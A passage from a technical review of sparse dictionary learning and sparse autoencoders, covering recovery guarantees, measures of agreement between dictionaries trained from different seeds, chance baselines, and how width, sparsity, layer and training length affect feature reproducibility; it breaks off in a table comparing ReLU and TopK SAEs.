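Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, learn overcomplete dictionaries without a starting dictionary. For a unit vector $u$, they consider the average of $\langle u, x\rangle^r$ over the inputs $x$, for an even power $r$. If $u$ is an atom, the inner product is usually small but occasionally large, and a high power magnifies the large values. The average is a polynomial in $u$, and the atoms therefore appear as its peaks.

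Real averages also contain an error, which can be much larger than the polynomial itself away from the atoms. This error can create many false peaks, so a method that climbs from a starting point could easily end on one. The sum-of-squares method instead solves a larger convex problem and extracts the atoms from the solution. Because this problem is convex, the solver can't get trapped, whatever its starting point.

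The guarantee holds under noise and doesn't require low coherence. It requires coefficients that are symmetric around zero, but Barak and colleagues point out that subtracting one input from another achieves this. The difference has up to twice as many active atoms as a single input.

Barak and colleagues' method is slow. If a small constant fraction of the atoms is active at once, it takes time of order $d^{\,O(\log d)}$. Greater accuracy also raises the exponent. Arora and colleagues estimate that an error of $\varepsilon$ takes time $d^{\,1/\varepsilon^{O(1)}}$ and that most applications need $\varepsilon$ to be about $1/k$. For $d = 768$ and $k = 40$, that is $768^{40}$, or about $10^{115}$ steps, even if the $O(1)$ is taken to be 1. An error of $1/\log d$, which is enough to start Arora and colleagues' own algorithm, would still take about $10^{19}$ steps. Barak and colleagues describe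 their method as efficient only in a theoretical sense, and they also suggest using its output to start a local search.

### A warm-up with a shrinking threshold

Liang and colleagues found that a warm-up for their alternating method worked about as well in practice as a tailored start and was much simpler. The method sets every coefficient below a threshold to zero. The warm-up starts with the identity matrix as the dictionary and a high threshold, so at first every coefficient is zero and the dictionary does not change. Each round lowers the threshold by a fixed factor. Once the largest coefficients exceed it, the dictionary begins to adapt to them. As smaller coefficients also exceed the threshold, the dictionary moves toward the true one, and once it is close enough, the local convergence theorem applies.

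The published illustration is a single run with five orthogonal atoms and 100 inputs, in which the method found all 126 nonzero coefficients. This case is easy from any start because every unit vector in five dimensions has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.45 with at least one of the five atoms, compared with about 0.15 for the best match in the example with 4,096 atoms. Liang and colleagues left the proof to future work.

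Starting from the identity matrix also removes the random seed, so repeated runs on the same data would agree even if the result were wrong. The result may still depend on the start, because rotating the data changes where the identity matrix lies relative to the true atoms.

### Group bias adaptation

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved a recovery theorem for an SAE trained from random weights with a simplified version of their method, group bias adaptation. The full method trains the weights by gradient descent but adjusts the biases by a separate rule. Every 50 steps, it compares each unit's firing frequency with a target. It lowers the bias of any unit that fires too often and raises the bias of any unit that fires on fewer than one input in a million. The units are split into ten equal groups with targets from 10% down to 0.1%, so that some units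 suit common features and others suit rare ones. The method needs neither an L1 penalty nor a fixed number of active units.

Chen and colleagues tested it on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, training SAEs of about 66,000 units on 100 million tokens. At equal sparsity, it reconstructed the activations about as well as a TopK SAE and better than an SAE with an L1 penalty. To test consistency, they trained each type of SAE on activations from one layer three times, with different initialization seeds, and counted the units that had a close counterpart in both other runs. They counted only the most strongly or most selectively active units, either the top 0.3% (about 200) or the top 0.05% (about 33).

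Group bias adaptation was more consistent than TopK in this test, but the L1 SAE was more consistent than both in three of the four comparisons. Chen and colleagues list among their contributions that the new method learns more consistent features than the benchmarks, which is true of TopK but not, in general, of L1. The test counted at most 200 units per SAE, so it provides little evidence about the other 65,800.

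The theorem covers a single group of units with fixed biases and an encoder tied to the decoder. It assumes that the true features have random Gaussian directions, that only a few are active per input, and that all are about equally common. Under these and a few other conditions, every true feature has at least one unit that points almost exactly along it after a constant number of training steps.

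Another condition limits how often features occur together. With $n$ true features, among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any given second feature must be well below $1/\sqrt n$, which is 1.6% for 4,096 features. A feature for one French word and a feature for French text in general would violate this, because the word almost never occurs outside French text. In simulations with 256 features, recovery dropped sharply as the overlap approached $1/\sqrt n$, so the limit is not just a product of the proof.

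### How much width can replace a good start

Chen and colleagues' theorem gets its good start from sheer numbers. Among enough random units, some will happen to favour each true feature. With $m$ units and $n$ true features in $d$ dimensions, every true feature has a unit whose cosine similarity with it is at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(m/n)}{d}},$$

while the same unit's similarity with any other true feature is at most about $\sqrt{4\ln n/d}$. The first number exceeds the second once $m$ is larger than $n^3$. For 4,096 true features, that means 69 billion units, over 4,000 times as many as in the 16-million-feature SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4.

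Even then, the start is not as close as most local theorems require. In 768 dimensions, both similarities are about 0.21 where they cross. Width raises the best match very slowly, from 0.15 with 4,096 units to 0.17 with 65,536 and 0.21 with 16 million. Width helps by giving each true feature a unit that is more similar to it than to any other true feature, which resembles the one-to-one match in Ruetz and Schnass's alternative condition.

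The feature must also be strong enough to overcome the unit's negative bias. If $k$ features of equal strength are active per input, and $p$ is the share of inputs on which a unit fires, this requires roughly

$$m \ge n\,\Big(\frac{1}{p}\Big)^{k} .$$

The theorem allows $p$ to be at most about $1/\sqrt n$, so the required width grows exponentially with $k$. For 4,096 true features with 40 active at once, that width exceeds $10^{75}$ units. A feature that is sometimes much stronger than the others in the same input needs far fewer units.

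Real training needs much less width than this. For 384 true features, $k = 3$ and $p = 0.01$, the formula requires 384 million units, but in Chen and colleagues' simulations with 384 features, SAEs with at most about 1,150 units were enough. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to a simplification in the proof, which makes the SAE's output vanishingly small so that each unit learns independently of the others. A feature is then learned only if some unit happens to start in the right place. In ordinary training, the units share one reconstruction error. Once a unit has learned a feature, that feature largely disappears from the error, and the other units move toward features that haven't been learned yet. This coordination can reduce the width needed far below what the theorem requires, but Chen and colleagues leave its analysis to future work.

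Even if an SAE had the required width, their theorem would not guarantee that two runs agree, because it guarantees only that each true feature has a unit. With 4,096 true features and 69 billion units, two runs could both contain every true feature and still differ in nearly all their units.

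## How agreement between two dictionaries is measured

The dictionaries from two runs can both contain every true feature and still differ in most of their atoms, so whether they agree depends on the measure. Nearly all measures start from the cosine similarities between the atoms of one dictionary and those of the other. They differ in how they pair the atoms and in what counts as a match.

### Five measures on one example

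Let runs A and B have three features each, with unit-length atoms $a_1, a_2, a_3$ and $b_1, b_2, b_3$ and these cosine similarities:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| $a_2$ | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| $a_3$ | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ are nearest to $b_1$, and no atom of run A is close to $b_3$.

The simplest measure is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), which Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace to a 2022 report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues. It averages the similarity between each atom of A and its nearest atom in B:

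$$\text{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(a_i, b_j).$$

In the example, going from A to B gives (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.75)/3 = 0.82. Going from B to A gives (0.90 + 0.75 + 0.20)/3 = 0.62, because $b_3$ has no counterpart in A, which the A-to-B score does not reflect. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages the two directions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares learned features with known vectors and averages over the known ones only, so learned features that match nothing do not lower the score.

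One-to-one matching gives every atom its own partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity, and the score is the average over its pairs:

$$H(A, B) = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)}).$$

The best of the six possible pairings matches $a_1$ to $b_3$, $a_2$ to $b_1$ and $a_3$ to $b_2$, for a score of (0.10 + 0.80 + 0.75)/3 = 0.55. It separates $a_1$ from $b_1$, the most similar pair in the table, because matching them would leave $a_2$ with a very dissimilar feature. A feature with a low matched similarity may therefore still closely resemble a feature in the other dictionary. Some papers instead report the distance $1 - H$, which is 0.45 here.

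The pairwise mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) of Song and colleagues uses absolute values:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})|.$$

Despite its name, PW-MCC compares directions, not activations. It ignores the sign of each similarity, so the −0.50 between $a_2$ and $b_3$ now counts as 0.50. This changes the best pairing, and the score becomes (0.90 + 0.50 + 0.75)/3 = 0.72. Ignoring the sign makes sense for classical dictionaries, where a negative coefficient can reverse an atom. SAE activations are never negative, so two opposite atoms push the reconstruction in opposite directions, but PW-MCC still counts them as a match.

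PW-MCC can also be low when both runs have recovered the true features. In a synthetic test with 80 true features and SAEs of 160 units, Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.95 between the true features and their matched units, but a PW-MCC of only 0.77 between runs. The 0.95 is an average over only the 80 matched units, while PW-MCC averages over all 160.

Paulo and Belrose count shared features instead of averaging. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors, which gives pairings $\pi_{\text{dec}}$ and $\pi_{\text{enc}}$. The shared fraction is the share of features $i$ for which

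$$\pi_{\text{dec}}(i) = \pi_{\text{enc}}(i) \quad\text{and both matched cosine similarities exceed } 0.7.$$

The decoder similarities in the example leave $a_2$ and $a_3$ as candidates. Suppose the encoder vectors give the same pairing, with a similarity of 0.80 for $a_2$ and 0.60 for $a_3$. Then only $a_2$ counts as shared, and the fraction is one third. This measure ignores how far a pair is from the threshold, so a pair at 0.69 counts as a complete miss and a pair at 0.71 as a complete match.

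Gerasimov and colleagues give each feature its own score, the reappearance probability. They choose one run as the anchor, train $N$ others and compute the share of those runs that contain a similar atom:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(a_i, b_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\},$$

where $b_j^{(k)}$ is atom $j$ of run $k$. With B as the only other run, all three features of A score 1, although two of them share a partner. If a further run contained a close match for $a_1$ alone, the scores would be 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Good estimates take many runs. Gerasimov and colleagues used 95 comparison runs in their main experiment, which gives a standard error of about 0.04 for a feature with a true probability of 0.75. They call a feature stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05, which means at least 91 or at most 4 of the 95 runs. Features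 that other runs found and the anchor missed never enter the calculation.

The choice between nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching matters much less in real SAEs than in this example. Paulo and Belrose found that the two methods pair most features identically and give almost the same shared fraction. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the features counted as matched by either method were counted as matched by both. Nearest neighbours are also much faster to compute. The running time of the Hungarian algorithm grows with the cube of the number of features, and one comparison of two 65,536-feature SAEs took Song and colleagues a few hours. The two methods can give different results when a dictionary contains many near-copies of the same atom. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) therefore also report the share of atoms that are neither dead nor duplicated.

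### The chance level

Two random dictionaries score above zero because each atom is compared with the best of many candidates. The approximation for random vectors given earlier, $\sqrt{2\ln m/d}$, puts the best cosine similarity at about 0.16 for 32,768 atoms in 768 dimensions and about 0.33 for 1,024 atoms in 128 dimensions. This is slightly high at these sizes; the true averages are nearer 0.15 and 0.29. An average of 0.4 is more than twice the chance level in the larger space but not far above it in the smaller one. *PhysSAE* (2026), on networks that solve physics equations, treats a mean matched similarity of about 0.35 as low consistency. Whether such a score is above chance depends on the layer's width and the number of atoms.

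Two dictionaries can score high by chance when the space has very few dimensions. Song and colleagues ran a synthetic test with 16 true features in only 8 dimensions, where two random dictionaries would have a PW-MCC of roughly 0.6. In that test, a ReLU SAE scored 0.63 against the true dictionary, which may be no better than chance, while the TopK SAE scored 0.97, which is clearly better than chance.

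In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), Liu derives a more accurate baseline from the distribution of the largest of many random inner products. The predicted baselines were within 0.03% of measured ones for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu then divides each MMCS score by the baseline to express it as a multiple of chance. On a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, with 128 dimensions, MMCS levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times chance, which implies a baseline of about 0.30. On one layer of the language model Pythia-410M, scores reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance.

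These multiples depend on the baseline, so they do not show that the runs on Pythia agreed more closely. With a baseline of 0.30, even identical dictionaries score 3.3 times chance. In Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions, the baseline for 1,000 to 10,000 atoms is about 0.10 to 0.12, so 4.5 times chance is a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Rescaling a score $s$ with baseline $s_0$ to $(s - s_0)/(1 - s_0)$ allows a fairer comparison, because the result is 0 at chance and 1 for identical dictionaries. The rescaled scores are about 0.6 for the small transformer and 0.4 to 0.5 for Pythia.

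A related workshop paper, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, computes a separate random baseline for every measure because one-to-one matching lowers the chance level and taking absolute values raises it. In short training runs on stored activations, the reconstruction error appeared to have converged while the decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the baseline. The paper also treats the scores of different pairs of runs as dependent. Nine training runs form 36 pairs, and error bars that treated those pairs as independent measurements would be too narrow.

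Random directions are a lenient baseline because SAE atoms tend to lie where the activations vary most, so two dictionaries can resemble each other more than random ones do without sharing any features. If the atoms occupied only 200 of 768 dimensions, the chance level would roughly double. This may partly explain why, in Paulo and Belrose's comparison, the pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings disagreed still had an average similarity of 0.33.

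A stricter control is to train SAEs on random data with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, which preserves their preferred directions but not their finer structure. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) uses a similar control, but to test what features do rather than to interpret cosine similarities. When two runs share some starting weights, their agreement before training is another baseline, and it can already be perfect.

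### Activations with a large mean

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin. If the activations lie far from the origin in one direction, vectors that point to different parts of the data can have small angles between them. Brzozowski and Chung compare this to the stars of a distant galaxy, which all appear in nearly the same direction from Earth.

Some methods use k-means centroids, the averages of clusters of similar activations, as starting atoms. Subtracting the mean activation from the data lowered the mean similarity between centroids from 0.362 to 0.002 on Pythia-160M and from 0.298 to −0.001 on the vision model DINOv2.

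The mean doesn't have to be huge to have this effect. Let two atoms be $\mu + u$ and $\mu + v$, where $\mu$ is the mean, and let $u$ and $v$ both have length $s$, be perpendicular to $\mu$ and have cosine similarity $c$ with each other. Then

$$\cos(\mu + u,\, \mu + v) = \frac{\|\mu\|^2 + s^2 c}{\|\mu\|^2 + s^2}.$$

If $u$ and $v$ are unrelated ($c = 0$), a mean about three quarters as long as $u$ and $v$ is enough to produce a similarity of 0.362. With that mean, two atoms whose similarity is 0.53 after centering have a similarity of 0.70 before centering, which passes the usual threshold. The mean inflates similarity less when the atoms really do agree, so a centered similarity of 0.90 rises only to 0.94.

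The problem mainly affects methods that keep atoms close to data points or cluster averages. An ordinary SAE can store the mean in its decoder bias, so its atoms don't need to contain it. Brzozowski and Chung subtract the mean before they compute centroids and train. They argue that also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is unjustified for language models, because the choice of coordinates is arbitrary.

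### Where to draw the line between match and miss

A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 46°, at which one atom accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length. Two atoms that each have a similarity of 0.7 with a third can be at right angles to each other. So if an atom from run A counts as the same feature as one from run B, and that atom counts as the same feature as one from run C, the atoms from A and C may still not match.

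A threshold of 0.7 is high enough to exclude chance matches in a large space. In 768 dimensions, it is more than 19 standard deviations above the average similarity of two random vectors. It remains unclear how similar two atoms must be to represent the same thing. Paulo and Belrose chose 0.7 after seeing that matched similarities form a high and a low cluster. When few pairs lie between the clusters, moving the threshold within the gap has little effect on the measured agreement.

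Song and colleagues examined whether matched features from two runs have similar meanings by having a language model write explanations of the features and rate how similar the explanations were from 1 to 10. The average rating was 4.1 for pairs with cosine similarities between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.3 for pairs above 0.58. These results support a threshold somewhere in the upper range, but the top group is too wide to show whether 0.7 is a better choice than 0.6 or 0.9, and each average comes from only 20 pairs.

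Other researchers use different thresholds. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) requires a similarity above 0.9 (an angle below 26°). Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold and found that raising it always lowered the share of stable features and increased the share of unstable ones, but did not change the ranking of the SAE types they compared. Rankings are therefore more reliable than the percentages, and percentages from papers with different thresholds are not comparable.

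### Dead features

Dead features can raise or lower measured agreement. The atom of a feature that has never been active stays near its random starting direction. If two runs start from different weights, these atoms match only at chance level. For example, if live features have an average similarity of 0.8, dead features average 0.15, and a fifth of each dictionary is dead, the overall average is 0.67. If the runs share their starting weights, the same dead atoms can match perfectly even though neither run learned them.

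*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* counts only features that were selected at least once in training. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* excludes features whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less. This filter removes some features that may still fire, but the similarities form two well-separated groups, so the exact cutoff hardly matters. Leaving out dead features makes the score easier to interpret but hides wasted capacity. A dictionary with 1,000 live features out of 16,000 could still get a perfect score, so the number of live features should be reported with the score.

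Resampling dead features can also increase agreement temporarily. In one of Liu's experiments, it raised the MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the score later fell below that of the baseline without resampling. A plausible reason is that resampling, as Bricken and colleagues practised it, points dead features toward poorly reconstructed inputs. Two runs on the same data may reconstruct the same inputs poorly and so receive similar new features, which then diverge with further training.

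### The same directions, different activations

All five measures compare weights, and none of them tests whether matched features fire on the same inputs. A simple test of this compares active sets. For one input, let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the sets of active features in the two runs, after matching. Their intersection over union is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A \cup S_B|}.$$

If each run has 40 active features and 23 of them match, the IoU is 23/57, or 0.40. The IoU counts a barely active feature as much as a strongly active one. The correlation between the activations of two matched features accounts for strength, but a few large activations can dominate it, and doubling all of one run's activations doesn't change it.

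Two SAEs can produce different codes because their encoders differ or because their dictionaries differ. To find out which, Nelson and colleagues applied a classical sparse-coding solver to each learned dictionary and compared the resulting codes. If these codes agree while the SAEs' own codes do not, the difference comes from the encoders.

Choi and colleagues used synthetic data to show that an encoder can produce inaccurate activations even when the dictionary is nearly correct. A TopK SAE recovered 3,072 true atoms in 768 dimensions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, but its activations had an average correlation of only 0.86 with the true ones. Optimizing the code separately for each input, with the dictionary fixed, raised the correlation to 0.95. With 12,288 true atoms, the dictionary similarity was 0.18 and the correlation 0.02. The failure is easier to see in the correlation,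 which is near zero, than in the similarity, which would be about 0.14 by chance.

Li combines direction and activation in one formula. A feature with unit atom $d$ and activation $z(x)$ adds $z(x)\,d$ to the reconstruction of input $x$. If its match in the other run adds $z'(x)\,d'$, the squared difference between their contributions, relative to the size of the original, is

$$\frac{\sum_x \|z'(x)\,d' - z(x)\,d\|^2}{\sum_x z(x)^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho .$$

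Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the atoms, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two lists of activations, and $r$ is the norm of the second list divided by the norm of the first. The error is zero only if all three equal 1. If the atoms are identical and the activations are equally strong but $\rho = 0.5$, the error is 1, the same as if the second run lacked the feature. If $c = 0.7$, the error is at least 0.51, however well the activations agree.

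To see whether such differences matter to the network, Li removed a feature's contribution from a layer of a vision model, separately removed the contribution of its match from another run, and compared how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the first feature. Of the 512 pairs at layer 6 of DINOv2 whose encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7, 208 failed. As a check, Li also made copies of SAEs that kept the same decoders but had their encoder rows moved to other features. None of the 640 pairs passed, although every pair had a decoder similarity of exactly 1.

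The formula predicted the outcome of this test better than the similarities of the weights did. Li added a rule based on the formula after the main tests, but the rule also did better on new images and on a second sample of features. It made 23 to 34 errors among 2,560 pairs in each of three settings, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule that required a decoder similarity of at least 0.96 and an encoder similarity of at least 0.71. In one of its errors, which persisted on images not used to find it, the two features differed by only 0.18 at the layer itself but by 0.45 at the output, after the later layers had processed the change.

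## How many features recur when only the seed changes

Published estimates of the share of features that recur range from 30% to more than 90%. Part of this spread comes from real differences between SAEs, which depend on the model, the type of SAE and the length of training. The rest arises because studies define a match differently.

### Nine runs on Pythia-160M

Paulo and Belrose first trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth MLP (the feedforward part of a transformer layer) in Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens of the model's training corpus. The two SAEs differed only in their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if both its encoder and decoder vectors matched, and by this rule the SAEs shared 42% of their features.

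They then trained seven more SAEs from other starting weights and compared all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features, or roughly 11,500, had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had a 42% chance of appearing in each other run, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, of features would be missing from all eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are, and a large group almost never recurs.

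The share of unmatched features shrank slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs. A power law that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero, so some features might stay unique however many SAEs one trained. That extrapolation is uncertain because it rests on only nine runs.

The lowest overlap, 30%, comes from SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. That model is 50 times the size of Pythia-160M, and the dictionaries were four times as large, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of dictionary size.

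### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$, on 1 billion tokens of activations from layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream (the running sum to which each layer adds its output). About 52% of features were stable (found in at least 95% of the other runs) and about 10% were unstable (found in at most 5%). The average feature recurred in 75% of the runs, which implies that the remaining 38% of features recurred in about 60% of runs on average.

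Another table in the same paper lists 45% stable and 8% unstable features for what appears to be the same configuration. This discrepancy is unexplained, so differences of a few points between settings may mean little.

Even with that allowance, these SAEs agreed much more than Paulo and Belrose's did. With only eight other SAEs for comparison, roughly a tenth of a GPT-2 SAE's features would have no match, versus 35% on Pythia-160M.

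### An average similarity of 0.80

Song and colleagues argue that the right type of SAE can achieve high consistency. They trained seven types, each with 16,384 features, on 500 million tokens from layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They measured agreement by PW-MCC, the average absolute cosine similarity between features after one-to-one matching. TopK SAEs reached about 0.80. BatchTopK SAEs also scored among the highest and were still improving when training ended.

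For each type, Song and colleagues searched over hyperparameters and kept the configuration whose runs agreed most, which favours a high score. The 0.80 is therefore what a TopK SAE can reach when tuned for agreement, and an SAE tuned for reconstruction might score lower. They describe the runs as differing in training randomness, which may include the order of the data as well as the initial weights.

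Similarity also varied widely around the average. In one pair of TopK SAEs, 83% of the matched feature pairs had a similarity above 0.58, while 8% were below 0.34. So even here, roughly 8% of features had no real counterpart, which is close to the unstable share on GPT-2.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

| Study | Activations | Features | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
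| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP output | 32,768 | encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP output | 131,000 | the same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | decoder match in one other run, on average | 75% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | decoder match in at least 95% of runs | 52% |
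| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | average decoder similarity | 0.80 |

The share of features that recur can depend heavily on the definition of recurrence. For the same 96 SAEs on GPT-2, 52% of features recur in nearly every run, 75% recur in an average run, and 90% recur in more than a handful of runs.

The average similarity of matched pairs does not determine what percentage of them pass a threshold. If every pair had a similarity of 0.80, all would pass a threshold of 0.7. If 65% of pairs were at 0.99 and the rest at 0.45, the average would still be 0.80, but only 65% would pass.

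The most comparable results come from two sets of SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M. Gerasimov and colleagues found 57% of features stable at layer 7 of a version of the model trained on deduplicated text, so an average pair of runs must share at least 54%. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% were shared. Their stricter rule, which also compares encoder vectors, probably explains some of the gap, but the two studies also took activations from different places in the model and trained their SAEs on different text.

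Results from outside language models vary just as much. The average matched similarity was 0.35 in *PhysSAE* and 0.72 in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), which used SAEs with 1,280 features on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The second paper's random baseline of 0.034 understates the chance level because it pairs features at random instead of taking the best match.

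Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems, and they are the better guide to what makes features recur.

### Dictionary width

On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlapped less across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues tried three widths at three layers of three models, with mixed results. The table shows results for the narrowest and widest dictionaries.

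| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 features | Unstable, 65,536 features | Stable, 16,384 features | Stable, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
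| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 6.4% | 11.4% | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 65.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 50.9% |

The stable share fell with width in seven of the nine settings, usually by less than ten percentage points. The unstable share rose in five and fell in four. The jump to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M is an outlier in the table. Dead features are one possible cause.

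In every row of the table, the wide dictionary has at least 2.4 times as many stable features as the narrow one, even where a smaller share of its features is stable. At layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the stable share drops from 68% to 51% with the wider dictionary, but the number of stable features triples, from about 11,200 to 33,400. A narrow SAE is therefore usually a little safer for picking a single feature, while a wide one is better for getting a long list of features that would recur in other runs.

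Some of the width effect may come from unfinished training, because Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs of every width on the same number of tokens. Liu trained SAEs on one layer of Pythia-410M, with widths from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations (roughly, the number of dimensions they use). An apparent threshold in width disappeared once the SAEs had trained for long enough, and all widths ended at about the same level of agreement between seeds.

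Synthetic data show how width could affect agreement between runs even after full training. When Song and colleagues used twice as many units as true features, the runs agreed less because they learned different near-copies of the same true features. Their test with too few units is harder to interpret. With 80 units for 800 true features in 20 dimensions, the SAEs scored 0.74 against the true features and 0.62 against each other, but random directions would score about 0.67 and 0.5, because 800 directions fill a 20-dimensional space so densely that one is always nearby.

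### The number of active features

Paulo and Belrose agree with Gerasimov and colleagues that a larger $k$ makes TopK SAEs less reproducible. On GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share from 62% to 50% and raised the unstable share from 5% to 12%. Explained variance improved from 0.862 to 0.902, so an experimenter who chooses $k$ by reconstruction alone will pick the less stable dictionary.

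Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tight limit leaves fewer equally good ways to decompose an input. This fits the uniqueness theorems, whose conditions on the dictionary become harder to satisfy as $k$ grows.

Song and colleagues expect that reducing $k$ eventually stops helping. On synthetic data with eight active features per input, recovery of the true dictionary was best at $k = 8$ and worsened faster below that value than above it. An SAE with too small a $k$ has to merge true features or ignore some of them. The test is a weak guide to real networks because the data had only eight dimensions. Any eight linearly independent atoms can reproduce any such input exactly, so good reconstruction at $k = 8$ is not evidence that the atoms are right. On GPT-2, stability kept rising as $k$ decreased to 32, the smallest value that Gerasimov and colleagues tried.

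### Layer and position in the network

Features from early layers are less reproducible. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features in the narrow SAEs fell from 22% at layer 4 to 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10, and in Gemma-2-2B it fell from 4% to 0.5% between layers 7 and 18. In Pythia-160M, reproducibility improved between layers 4 and 7 but not after that. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained 21 SAEs on each layer of GPT-2, and again the stable share rose with depth while the unstable share fell. Paulo and Belrose likewise found lower overlap in the early layers of Pythia-160M and nearly constant overlap in the middle, but overlap dropped at the last layer.

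Overlap also depends on which part of the layer the SAE is trained on, but the effect differs between models. In GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small language model, SAEs trained on MLP outputs overlapped more than SAEs trained on the residual stream, but in Pythia they did not.

### Training time and amount of data

Longer training makes dictionaries from different seeds more alike in every study that varied training length. Their similarity keeps rising long after reconstruction stops improving. On a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, Liu found that the reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, when dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Their similarity went on rising for more than 1,000 epochs. An arithmetic task has few distinct inputs, so the SAE trains on the same ones repeatedly, and the fifty-to-one ratio between these two training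 times may not carry over to language models.

The best available evidence on longer training comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained for 10 billion tokens, ten times the usual amount. The share of unstable features, which almost never recur, levelled off at about 8%, or some 1,300 of 16,384. The share of stable features was still growing slowly, so longer training seems to help mainly the features that already recur in some runs. The unstable share was 10% at 1 billion tokens, and the drop to 8% is no larger than the unexplained difference between the paper's two tables.

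Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data. On Gemma-2-2B, increasing it from 5 to 50 million tokens raised the overlap with their 500-million-token reference from 2% to 29% for a BatchTopK SAE and from 28% to 47% for a ReLU SAE. Good reconstruction needed far less data. One of their BatchTopK SAEs preserved 97.9% of the language model's predictive performance after 5 million tokens and 98.7% after 500 million (on a scale where replacing the activations with zeros preserves none).

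The weakly trained dictionaries were still related to the reference. At 5 million tokens, matching the BatchTopK SAE's features by encoder vector and by decoder vector separately gave the same counterpart for 67% of features, although the average decoder similarity was only 0.45. This suggests that features first reach a rough direction and then turn slowly toward their final one. If so, a similarity threshold of 0.7 detects them late.

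It is unclear whether the amount of data or the number of training steps drives this result. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation only once. With their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations provide about 2,400 steps and 500 million provide about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be true. If the small runs were also short, the experiment again shows that atoms don't settle during brief training. Either way, the experiment varies the data, not the seed.

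### The dispute over ReLU and TopK

The type of SAE makes a larger difference than most of these factors, but the studies disagree about its direction. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlap more between seeds than TopK SAEs do, even at equal sparsity. They add that earlier work had reported more than 90% shared features for ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same ordering:

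| SAE type on GPT-2, layer 7 | Active features per input | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
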